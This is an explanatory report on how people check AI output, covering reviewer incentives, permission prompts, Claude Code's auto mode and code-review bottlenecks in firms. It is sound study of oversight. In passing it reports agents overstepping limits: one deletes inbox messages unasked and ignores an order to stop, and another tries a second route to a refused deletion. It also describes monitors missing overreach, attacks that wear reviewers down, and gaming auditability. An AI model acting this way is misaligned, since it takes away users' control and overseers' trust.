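Employers can try to compensate with money, but the price rises as the model improves. The Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. The worked example shows how it arises. Suppose that a firm can't see whether a reviewer checked a draft, so it pays a bonus whenever the final draft turns out to be right. As before, the check takes 15 minutes (*v*) and misses a quarter of errors (*m*). It increases the reviewer's chance of a bonus only if the draft was wrong and the check finds the error, so the bonus has to exceed

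v ÷ ((1 − p)(1 − m))

| Accuracy of the model (*p*) | Chance that the check changes the result | Bonus needed, in minutes of pay |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 100 |
| 95% | 3.75% | 400 |
| 99% | 0.75% | 2,000 |

At 99% accuracy, the firm has to offer a bonus of more than 33 hours' pay to get a 15-minute check. It pays the bonus almost every time, because nearly all drafts are right whether or not anyone checks them. If a missed error loses the firm 60,000 minutes, the check saves about 450 minutes per draft on average, which is 30 times the working time it takes but much less than the bonus. The firm could recover some of the money by cutting base pay, but only until base pay reaches zero.

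*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if reviewers' pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping them checking grows without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero. The proof leaves out professional pride and the fear of being blamed, which motivate many reviewers without a bonus. The result also depends on the firm seeing only the final outcome. A firm that plants known errors can measure whether reviewers are checking and reward them for that instead.

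### More work for the same reviewers

Even reviewers who stay vigilant have limited time. In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) considers fields such as patent examination and academic peer review, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easier to produce. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half, since 3 × ½ = 1.5.

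Suppose the agency used to receive 1,000 applications, of which 100 were harmful, and its reviewers missed 20% of those, so it approved 20 harmful applications. It now receives 3,000, of which 150 (5%) are harmful. If reviewers still miss 20%, it approves 30 harmful ones. To keep that number at 20, they would have to reduce their miss rate to about 13%.

Reviewers will probably miss a larger share of harmful applications than the example assumes, because they are unlikely to give three times as many applications the same attention. If each review takes 20 minutes, the work grows from about 333 hours to 1,000. Suppose the agency hires nobody, and its reviewers examine a random third of the applications properly and approve the rest unread. They see 50 of the harmful applications and miss ten of those, and they approve the other 100 unread. Harmful approvals rise to 110, more than five times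 the original number, even though the average application is safer than before.

Reviewers might instead spend less time on every application. Naito cites research on patent examiners who got fewer hours for each application when they were promoted. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

Whether the agency is worse off also depends on the benefits of the other applications. In the simple version of the example, harmful approvals fall from 2% of applications to 1%. If the agency approves medicines, three times as many applications could include many more useful medicines. Naito replies that what matters in high-risk fields is the absolute number of serious failures. That priority is reasonable for an agency whose errors can kill people, but it ignores the people whom additional good medicines would have saved.

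Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in the previous month, and that the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Hiring more reviewers can help for a while. If review work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which they fall behind by 2.6 years. Naito excludes cases such as a hospital with a fixed staff and caseload, where using AI for diagnosis doesn't bring in more patients. Firms that use AI internally can also limit how much they produce, so we can't tell from the patent figures whether their reviewers are overloaded.

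### What improves detection

People can check well under the right conditions. *For the record* cites one set of results in which human review cut clinically significant errors in medical notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The errors were frequent, so reviewers had good reason to look for them. A clinician reviewing notes of their own consultation can also compare them with what they remember, which an analyst reading a model's brief on an unfamiliar subject can't do.

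Telling reviewers where to look also seems to help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT 5.1, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a standard test, and a coloured traffic light and a score for each recommendation, with the scores derived from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

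The improvement is encouraging, but the interval is wide, and the gain isn't purely from human vigilance because the cues came from machine checkers. If those checkers make the same mistake as ChatGPT, a green light could make a doctor trust the wrong answer more.

Another approach is to make people think before they accept an answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier study that tried several ways of doing this, such as making people wait before they saw the AI's explanation. Participants accepted fewer wrong answers, but they also accepted fewer right ones, and they did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that chose a design based on its users' preferences might well pick one that helped them catch fewer errors.

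Reviewers who already have their own answer are harder to mislead. The experts in *EduPanel* missed more than half of the planted errors, but they changed only 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong, compared with 17% when it was right. An expert could miss a bad rating without adopting it. However, reviewers have to do the task themselves to form their own answer, which uses up most of the time the model was supposed to save.

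## How products are built around the human check

A person halfway through a task usually knows what should come next, so checking a suggestion for the next step takes much less effort than checking a finished report on an unfamiliar subject. Many early language model products relied on this by using a design called suggest-and-confirm, in which the model proposes something and nothing takes effect until a person accepts it. How well the design works depends on how much the person has to check at once, what they already know about the right answer, and whether they can undo a mistake.

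### Autocomplete

GitHub released Copilot in 2021 as an autocomplete tool for programmers. When a programmer pauses, Copilot sends a model part of the code written so far. The model's suggestion, which may be the rest of a line or a whole function, appears in grey text at the cursor. Pressing Tab inserts it as ordinary, editable code, and typing something else dismisses it. *What is it like to program with artificial intelligence?* (Sarkar, Gordon and colleagues, 2022) describes how programmers steer the model by writing a comment in plain English that explains what the next piece of code should do.

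In one example from *Reading Between the Lines* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2022), a programmer wanted to find the position of the largest value in a table of correlations between a dataset's features. The programmer wrote a comment asking for that position, excluding any 1s. Copilot suggested a line of code that found the largest values but not their positions. The programmer rejected it, reworded the comment and accepted the next suggestion.

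The first suggestion was wrong but did almost no harm, because it was one line long, the programmer already knew what the line had to do, and dismissing it took one keystroke.

Mozannar and colleagues asked 21 programmers to do short tasks with the August 2022 version of Copilot, then watch a recording of their screen and label what they had been doing at each moment. Participants accepted 34% of the 1,024 suggestions, and individual rates ranged from 14% to 61%. Even so, 17 of the 21 agreed that Copilot had helped them finish faster. The study had no comparison group, and the early experiments it cites had mixed results. In one, programmers with Copilot took 55.8% less time to write a web server. In another, participants did not save a significant amount of time with Copilot but preferred having it.

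Checking suggestions took up 22.4% of the average session, more than any other activity. Writing new code took 14%. Rejecting one suggestion takes little time, but a programmer may see dozens in an hour. Suppose a programmer spends three seconds on each suggestion they reject and seven on each one they accept, which is about the study's average for suggestions that programmers read before accepting. With an acceptance rate of 34%, checking 100 suggestions takes 436 seconds. If each accepted suggestion saves 15 seconds of typing, the programmer avoids 510 seconds of typing and saves about a minute overall. They would break even at an acceptance rate of about 27%. Autocomplete can therefore be useful even when most suggestions are wrong, but only if people can reject them very quickly.

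Current models make much better suggestions, so these rates are now mainly of historical interest. The study's finding that programmers often accept suggestions before properly checking them is more likely to still hold. Participants did this to see the code with the editor's usual syntax colouring or to find out what Copilot would suggest next. They later edited 53% of these suggestions, compared with 18% of those they had checked first. Including the checks made after acceptance raised the average checking time for the suggestions accepted early from about 3 seconds to 15.

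A company that counts every press of the Tab key as approval of the code will therefore overestimate how good its suggestions are. Mozannar and colleagues recommend counting the suggestions that are still in the code after, say, ten minutes. This is a better measure, but a wrong line can stay in the code much longer than that.

The correlation example may contain such an error. Every feature correlates perfectly with itself, so the largest value in a correlation table is normally 1. The reworded comment no longer mentioned leaving out the 1s, and the accepted code finds the largest value in the whole table. Unless the programmer had already removed those entries, the code would report that each feature is most strongly correlated with itself.

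### Making longer outputs easier to check

A draft email is longer than a line of code, but it has some of the same advantages for the person checking it. The sender knows the recipient and roughly what they want to say, and the email goes out only when they press send. They can easily notice a wrong tone or a promise they didn't mean to make, but they are less likely to notice an error about something they didn't know, or the absence of a point they had forgotten. Clinicians reviewing notes of their own consultations also know roughly what the text should say.

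When people don't have the answer in mind, a product can help them check the output in other ways. *Co-audit* (Gordon, Negreanu and colleagues at Microsoft, 2023) uses its title to mean any tool-assisted way of checking AI output. The researchers point out that a check can also show that the user asked for the wrong thing. Correcting the output then doesn't help until the user changes the request.

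One tool translates code back into plain English. If a spreadsheet user asks for average monthly sales, the model writes a short program, and the tool describes it in two steps: create a new column, and fill it with the sales column divided by 12. Even a user who can't read code can then see that the program is right only if the sales column contains yearly totals. The description doesn't reveal errors in the sales figures, and the user has to trust that it matches the program.

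Another tool, ColDeco, breaks a calculation into intermediate columns and groups the spreadsheet's rows by how the program handled them. In the researchers' example, a program is supposed to turn people's first, middle and last names into initials. ColDeco separates the rows that received initials from those that wrongly received a missing value. The user can then check a row or two from each group instead of scrolling through the whole table. But rows in a group share only the steps the program took, so a few correct ones don't guarantee that the rest are right.

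Links to sources mainly save the reader from searching for evidence. As with the citations from the legal research tools, the reader still has to open the page and decide whether it supports the claim. A link that opens at the right sentence saves more time than one that opens a 60-page report. Neither link shows whether the source is reliable or whether the model left out a better source that contradicts it.

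Other products highlight the parts of an answer to which the model assigned the lowest probability. Gordon and colleagues describe an experimental search tool that coloured measurements according to the probabilities the model assigned to its words. Users spotted incorrect information faster with the colours. But the colours draw attention away from errors to which the model assigned a high probability. Gordon and colleagues warn that people can rely too much on tools for checking a model's output, as well as on the model itself.

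Products usually show edits to an existing text or program as a diff, which marks deleted lines in red and new ones in green, so the reader doesn't have to compare the two versions line by line. A diff doesn't show whether a change will break something in another file, or whether the model should have changed a line that it left alone. Seeing the changes clearly also doesn't guarantee a careful review. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as the work of a language model, but did not review it more thoroughly overall.

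### Checks that only need a look

The programmer Alperen Keles argues that our ability to verify software limits what we can build with language models more than the models' ability to write it does. Keles contrasts a web page with the server behind it. Someone who asks a model for a web page can see almost immediately where the result differs from what they wanted, and can tell the model what to fix. To check a server, they have to prepare test inputs, send them, perhaps set up some temporary data, and compare the replies with what they expected.

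Keles suggests that this is why people began using models for web pages sooner than for servers. The explanation is plausible, but Keles admits that the evidence is anecdotal and that an attractive page also makes a more impressive demonstration. Looking at a page also fully checks only its visible parts, as in the Instagram example.

The advantage of web pages also depends on a person doing the checking. Keles notes that writing automated tests for a server is much easier than trying it out by hand, but programmers have struggled for 30 years to write good ones for what appears on a screen. A product that checks output with software instead of relying on users might therefore do better with servers than with web pages.

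*How to tackle unreliability of coding assistants* (2023), a memo from the software consultancy Thoughtworks, describes how one programmer makes such judgements. When an assistant recommended an unfamiliar HTML element, the programmer put it in a file and opened it in a browser, which quickly confirmed that the element existed. When the programmer needed a security setting for a web application, they ignored the assistant's answer and consulted a trusted source. A browser can show that a page loads with the setting, but not whether the setting will stop an attack.

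The memo also recommends giving up on a suggestion that doesn't quickly prove useful. Its author once spent about ten minutes trying to get a diagram to display before finding in the official documentation that the assistant had got the syntax completely wrong.

People could choose between AI products more easily if they knew in advance how long the outputs took to check. In *From Output Quality to Auditability*, Qian and Ge (November 2026) proposed that benchmarks report the effort of verification alongside accuracy. They divide this effort into putting an output into a form that someone can check, checking it, and establishing that the check is reliable. They recommend reporting the three separately, because minutes of an expert's time and minutes of computing time don't add up to a meaningful total.

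In one example, an AI research agent reports that a new method scored 58.1 on a mathematics test, up from 52.3 for the old one. Both scores are genuine, but they come from different versions of the test, so they can't be compared. A reviewer who reads only the prose might spend 40 minutes of computing time rerunning the new method, get 58.1 again and approve the report. If the report listed the test version beside each score, software could find the mismatch in about three seconds.

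These times are invented for illustration, and Qian and Ge present a research plan without an experiment. The example also works because the flaw happens to be in something the structured report records. Qian and Ge acknowledge that a system could learn to produce reports that seem easy to check but are no more accurate, which would be another form of gaming.

### Choosing how much to hand over

Agents make these checks harder to design. They do more work at a time, the user may not know what steps the work requires, and some actions, such as sending a message, are impossible to undo.

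In his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's former director of AI, recommends letting users decide how much an agent does before they check it. He calls this control an "autonomy slider". His example is the code editor Cursor, which at its lowest setting completes the line the programmer is typing. At higher settings it rewrites a selected passage, a whole file or anything in the project. The search company Perplexity offers a similar choice between a quick search, a longer one and a "deep research" report that takes about ten minutes.

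Karpathy describes working with AI as a loop in which the model generates and the person verifies, and argues that products should help people complete this loop as quickly as possible. They can do so by making the output easier to check, such as by showing a diff, and by having the model produce less at once. He said he was always scared of very large diffs, because although a model can write 1,000 lines of code instantly, he still has to make sure that they work and don't introduce security problems. He also advises writing more specific prompts, because output from a vague prompt is more likely to fail the check, and the user then has to start again.

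His caution comes partly from self-driving cars. In 2013 a friend gave him a 30-minute ride in one around Palo Alto, and it drove perfectly. Twelve years later, engineers were still working on the problem. Rare errors can easily go unseen in a half-hour ride or in a few trials of an agent.

An agent's autonomy is separate from its ability. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has instead of letting it rise automatically as models improve. For example, a company can put a very capable model in a product that often requires the user's permission to act.

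Users decide for themselves how closely to supervise a product. According to a jc-aiwiki summary of Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of sessions. Among people who had used it at least 750 times, this rose to over 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%, which suggests that experienced users had replaced some approvals with watching for trouble. But Claude Code required approval for every action by default at the time, so part of the change may be people adjusting the product to suit preferences they had from the start, according to Anthropic's text in The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

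### Asking permission for each action

Permission prompts apply suggest-and-confirm to an agent's actions. Claude Code would show the user a command before running it and wait for them to allow or refuse it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these prompts.

Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign that many people approve commands without reading them. The rate alone doesn't establish that, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic commissioned an experiment that provides better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it was measuring. At some point in each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it.

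The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Some of this decline may be because people who don't read prompts can get through more of them, so they make up more of the testers who got that far. The testers were also working on a project set up for the study, where a mistake couldn't hurt them. A developer with access to a company's customer records would probably be more careful. Even so, a refusal rate of 13.6% would have to rise a great deal to be acceptable.

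When Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, which uses a language model to judge each action, the check blocked 937 of them (89.0%). The human testers had refused only six of the 116 commands it allowed, so adding their review of those commands would have raised the detection rate only to 89.6%.

Users rejected plans much more often, turning down 39% of those Claude presented before starting work. A user can compare a plan with what they asked for, whereas judging a single command may require knowing exactly what it will do to the computer. People also see far fewer plans than commands. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach or have thought of something to add, so the higher rate doesn't show that they catch a larger share of errors.

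Anthropic responded by removing most of the approval prompts. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user has chosen another setting. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps. The agent can freely read files and edit those in the current project. An automated check reviews riskier actions, such as running commands or contacting outside services. If it blocks one, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the product goes back to prompting the user for approval.

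The automated check also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post, reports that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's staff. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" a proposed change, for instance, doesn't give an agent permission to overwrite the project's history.

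Anthropic concedes in the earlier post that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who had been reviewing every action carefully, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for more dangerous work.

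### Setting rules in advance

Products can also reduce the number of prompts by letting people decide once what an agent may do, but this only works if software enforces the decision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox without asking and ignored her when she told it to stop.

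Yan tested enforced rules on 113 people who didn't work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and shopping. The assistant took 11 actions that were necessary for its tasks and seven that went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions through and referred the rest to the person, including all seven that went too far. The third group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

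| | Approve every action | Model refers some actions | Rules set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time spent on decisions, in seconds | 142 | 120 | 129 |

The people who set rules had the worst protection. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them later, and they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. People who were asked to approve every action approved 40% of the same kinds of request. Yan's study can't explain the difference, but people who had written rules may have felt that they had already dealt with the risk. Participants were also not assigned to groups fully at random, because Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group only.

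Some of the unrequested actions may have been welcome. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate. But the group also approved 32% of the other unrequested actions, and about a third of its members let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet. They had only 18 decisions to make, so a long day of prompts can't fully explain these approvals.

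An action's description may also leave out information a person needs to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that this information may be elsewhere in the agent's work. For example, an agent might ask to copy a customer list into a folder, and an hour later ask to share the folder with a supplier. Each request seems reasonable on its own, but together they give the supplier the customer list. The same paper cites research showing that the action a user approves can differ from the one the software carries out.

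Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle agents' permission requests and surveyed another 115. Most were comfortable with limited, low-risk access and stricter about sensitive data or destructive actions. But they checked less when they were short of time or trusted the agent. The researchers conclude that products shouldn't treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, since it may only mean the user is tired. They also suggest that products distinguish between refusing one action and refusing the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that can't delete a file with one command may try to delete it with another.

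Companies have started to ask for fewer approvals and make each one more informative. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft wants agents to refer only uncertain or high-impact actions to people. Amazon's agent platform lets a person either approve an action or change its details first. The document also warns of attacks that flood reviewers with requests to wear them down, or show them a harmless-looking summary of something dangerous.

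### Checking every step or only the result

Many agents do the whole task without asking for approval, and the user then inspects the result. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes this design as dominant and treats the choice of when to check as a scheduling problem. In its experiment, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 48 participants preferred checks during the task to a single check at the end.

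A simple calculation shows why something in between can be better than either extreme. Suppose that a task has 20 steps of three minutes each, and each step has a 5% chance of going wrong. The user checks the work after every *k* steps. A check takes two minutes and always finds a mistake if there is one, in which case the agent repeats the steps since the last check. The average total time in minutes is

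(20 ÷ k) × (3k + 2) ÷ 0.95ᵏ

| Steps between checks | Average number of checks | Average total time, in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.1 | 105 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 86 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 107 |
| 20 | 2.8 | 173 |

Checking after every step takes up a lot of the user's time, while checking only at the end often means repeating an hour's work. With a more reliable agent, the user can check less often. If the chance of a mistake falls to 0.5% per step, finishing the task takes an average of 69 minutes with a single check at the end, compared with 101 minutes with a check after every step.

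The calculation leaves out the fact that reviewing 20 steps takes longer than reviewing one, which favours frequent checks. It also leaves out the fact that people who face constant requests stop reading them, as Anthropic's testers did, which favours fewer checks. The calculation also depends on the agent being able to return to the last good step, so it fits editing a document much better than sending payments.

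Designers can make more mistakes reversible. Programmers use version control, which keeps earlier versions of their files, so Anthropic's auto mode lets an agent edit a project without asking. Version control protects only the work that someone has saved to it. Some commands discard unsaved changes, so before an agent runs one, Anthropic now gives its automated check information about what would be lost.

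To limit harm outside the project without judging each action, a developer can run the agent in a sandbox, a restricted environment that cuts it off from other files and systems. But Anthropic says sandboxes take a lot of work to maintain, because someone has to configure each new capability and any task that needs the internet breaks the isolation. A sandbox also doesn't ensure that the program the agent writes will work.

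It makes sense for a product to ask for approval before the few steps that nobody can reverse, such as a payment or a public post, and to leave the rest for a later review. That review can be large. The self-driving company Nuro, one of the customers in Anthropic's announcement, runs research agents in auto mode overnight. By morning the agents have produced finished pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) that Nuro's engineers have to review.

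## Is review now the main constraint? Evidence from workplaces

A stage of production is a bottleneck if speeding it up would add a lot to total output and speeding up the other stages would add little. A pile of pull requests waiting for Nuro's engineers in the morning doesn't show that review limits how much software the company produces, because they may clear it by lunch.

Suppose a team's programmers submit 100 changes a week and its reviewers can handle 110. AI raises submissions to 136. The team can finish only 110 of them, so the queue grows by 26 a week. After ten weeks, 260 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait more than two weeks for review. Real queues seldom grow like this for long, because programmers switch from writing to reviewing, or reviewers start to skim. But if review is a bottleneck, the first effects of AI should be more code, longer waits for review and a much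 smaller rise in finished work. A study that measures only how fast people write code will miss the last two effects.

### Hundreds of firms before and after adoption

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, by the Harvard economists Chen and Stratton (2026), is the largest study to follow work through all these stages. It uses records of pull requests, calendars and "issues" from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the activity of engineering teams. Issues are pieces of work that a team lists in a tracking system and closes when the code is in use.

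Firms adopted coding agents at different times, so Chen and Stratton compare how each firm's output changed after adoption with how output changed over the same months at firms that had not adopted (a staggered difference-in-differences design). This works only if output in the two groups would have followed similar paths without the agents. Chen and Stratton argue that it would have, because the date of adoption depends largely on how long a firm takes over security checks, legal approval and trials. The comparison could still mislead if firms tended to reorganise their engineering teams when they bought agents.

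The economists updated the paper on 14 November. The later figures below come from the software writer Chris Woodruff's account of that version in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

| Change after firms adopted agents | August version | November version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the sample | 718 | 655 |
| Data run to | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
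| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Issues resolved | No significant change | +13.7% (borderline) |
| Time from submission to approval | Longer | +56.1% |

The results are what we would expect if review were a bottleneck. In the November version, pull requests wait 59.9% longer for a reviewer to pick them up, and the review then takes 58.5% longer. Firms also need about 19% more pull requests for each issue they resolve.

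The average number of items in a queue equals the rate at which they arrive times the average time each one stays. With 35.7% more pull requests, each open for 56.1% longer, a typical firm would therefore have about 2.1 times as many awaiting approval at any moment as before.

Engineers are probably not closing bigger issues than before, which would have made a count of issues understate their output. For the August version, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average. However, the predicted time would not change if engineers built the same feature better.

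Finished work may be starting to catch up. The August version ruled out an increase of more than 12% in resolved issues, and the November estimate is slightly above 12%. The samples differ, so comparing the two figures doesn't reliably show a change over time, but better agents and more practice with them would both increase the number of resolved issues.

### Did reviewers lower their standards?

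Earlier in the week he read the new version, Woodruff had written that most teams approve extra AI-written code without reviewing it properly. He changed his mind because the study found that comments per change had risen by 38.6%, while bug reports per developer had not changed significantly. He concluded that the typical firm responds by reviewing code more carefully.

Chen and Stratton estimate that firms cut the labour they spent on coding by 22.7% and increased the labour they spent on review by 43.4%. The amount of code rose by 44%. If these estimates are comparable, reviewers spend about as long on each line as they did before. Firms seem to have kept up their standards by moving people from writing to reviewing, but changes still wait longer for review.

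Hiring more reviewers may not help quickly. According to Woodruff, people who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and a new employee needs time to learn it. He also notes that firms that pay for engineering analytics are probably more disciplined than most, and that bug reports are a poor guide to serious failures. One of the 21 engineers Chen and Stratton interviewed said AI-generated code had caused outages at the engineer's company.

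The economists also simulate the next five years. If review continues at its current pace, software output rises 57.8% by 2031, or about 10% a year, and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises 341.4%, or about 35% a year. The simulations show how much output firms could lose if review stays slow, but they are not evidence that it will. According to Woodruff, 79.1% of the firms had already adopted AI review tools, though people still did most of the reviewing.

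### Why faster coding adds so little

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also find that the gains from AI are large where people write code and much smaller where they release it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. An elasticity of zero would mean that more of one is useless without more of the other, while a very high value would mean that either could do the whole job.

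A standard formula shows how restrictive 0.25 is. If AI and people have equal weight, then

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the contribution of AI and *H* is the contribution of people, both starting at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Making *A* ten times as large raises it by 26%, and increasing it further adds almost nothing. Doubling both inputs doubles the output.

The equal weights are only for illustration, and an elasticity estimated from past data may not hold for future tools. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers expect AI to be able to address the human bottlenecks as it improves. An AI that could take over a reviewer's job would raise *A* and also make the firm less dependent on *H*.

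### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity with AI within a year, measured by pull requests merged per engineer each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company nearly reached its target in the tenth month.

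Most of the increase came well after the announcement. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. With strict controls for the calendar month, it reached about 1.5 times the earlier level. The added pull requests were larger than before, and more of them were features and bug fixes, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. By the end, AI had written about 90% of pull requests.

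The company merged nearly twice as much, so review was not a fixed limit. Each reviewer came to handle about twice as many pull requests, automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. This is closer to what Woodruff had first expected than to what Chen and Stratton found.

A firm can therefore shorten its queue by checking less, so a short queue doesn't prove it has enough reviewers. At this company, checking less had no visible effect on quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and so did the number of fixes after merging. Perhaps the missing comments would have prevented few serious errors, or better models and automated reviewers made up for their absence. But these measures include only problems that somebody noticed and dealt with, so they leave out code that works but that nobody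 on the team understands.

The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI. It put no limit on what developers could spend on the tools, and He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound. Even there, developers gained little in repositories created before 2022. Because merged pull requests were both the target and the measure of success, the study can't show whether customers received twice as much useful software.

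### Meta's backlog

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of code changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year. The company attributes more than 80% of that increase to AI agents. The amount of code in each change submitted by a person grew by 105.9%. If other changes grew as much, each developer would be responsible for about three times as much code as the year before. Over the same period, reviewers got to a smaller share of changes within 24 hours, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting for review.

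Meta responded with a system called RADAR, which approves some changes automatically and sends riskier ones to people. By the time of the study, it had reviewed 535,290 changes and put 331,720 of them into use. The paper reports that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%", which can't be right, since a 100% reduction would bring the time to zero. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, takes it to mean that changes closed 3.3 times as fast.

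Many of these changes had probably been waiting only for a human reviewer. But RADAR handles simpler-than-average changes, which would probably have closed faster under human review too.

The same problem affects Meta's safety figures. Changes that RADAR reviewed caused serious failures in live systems at one fiftieth the rate of other changes. Adams and colleagues say, for example, that the 10% of changes that Meta's risk score rates riskiest can include 60% of those that cause such failures. A change in that group would then be 13.5 times as likely to cause a failure as a change outside it. An automatic reviewer that received only lower-risk changes could therefore seem very safe, even if it approved all of them. The researchers, all of whom work at Meta, acknowledge that their comparison does not measure cause and effect.

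Some research seems to point the other way. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from AI agents merged faster on average than those from people, although four of the five agents drew more comments. The researchers suggest that agents may get narrower and better-defined tasks, such as updating documentation. Time to merge leaves out rejected pull requests, and He and colleagues cite research in which reviewers accepted fewer pull requests from agents than from people. More importantly, agents and people submit work to the same reviewers, so comparing the two groups won't show whether agents lengthen everyone's wait.

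### What reviewers say

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. They do not name the company, but three of the four researchers work at Microsoft. Of the respondents who compared their ability to keep up with reviews before and after AI, 56% said it had become more difficult and 22% said less. They also compared how often they met particular problems:

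| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author could not explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The reviewer felt pressure to go faster | 42% | 13% |
| The change lacked evidence of adequate testing | 34% | 34% |
| The description left out needed context | 20% | 47% |

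AI has made some parts of the job easier. For instance, models write good descriptions of changes, which probably explains the last row. But a clear description doesn't mean that the author understands the change.

Of the reviewers who answered, 78% said AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% said it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than people who didn't. Newman and colleagues think that a heavy workload leads people to try AI, and one interviewee had built a review agent for that reason. If so, the tools could be helping a great deal without the comparison showing it.

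Another possibility is that AI speeds up each review, but the number of reviews grows enough to outweigh the time saved. If a reviewer spends 20% less time on each pull request but receives 50% more of them, total reviewing time still rises by 20%.

AI may also save less time than people think. In its 2025 trial, METR gave 16 experienced open-source programmers 246 real tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the programmers afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. That result is now out of date. In a February 2026 update, METR estimated that AI reduced completion time by 18% for programmers returning from the first study and by 4% for new recruits, though both uncertainty ranges included zero. Many programmers had also become unwilling to work without AI, so they declined to take part or held back some tasks. As a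 result, METR probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most.

Models have improved a lot since both results, so the trial doesn't show how much time they save today. It is still a good reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much faster they have become. The reports of difficulty in the Newman survey need similar care, because only about 9% of recipients responded, and those struggling with reviews may have been more likely to do so.

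### Who pays for the check

Several of Newman's interviewees complained about colleagues who submit AI-written code without reading it. When a reviewer asks for a correction, the author may pass the comment to an agent and send back whatever it produces. One reviewer described trying to coach the AI through the author and eventually failing.

Authors can save time by submitting a generated change even when the team loses time. Suppose a change takes its author five minutes to generate and a reviewer 30 minutes to check, and has a one-in-ten chance of saving the author an hour. The author spends five minutes for an expected gain of six, but the team spends 35 minutes for the same six. When a change took all afternoon to write, authors had a good reason not to submit one with such poor odds.

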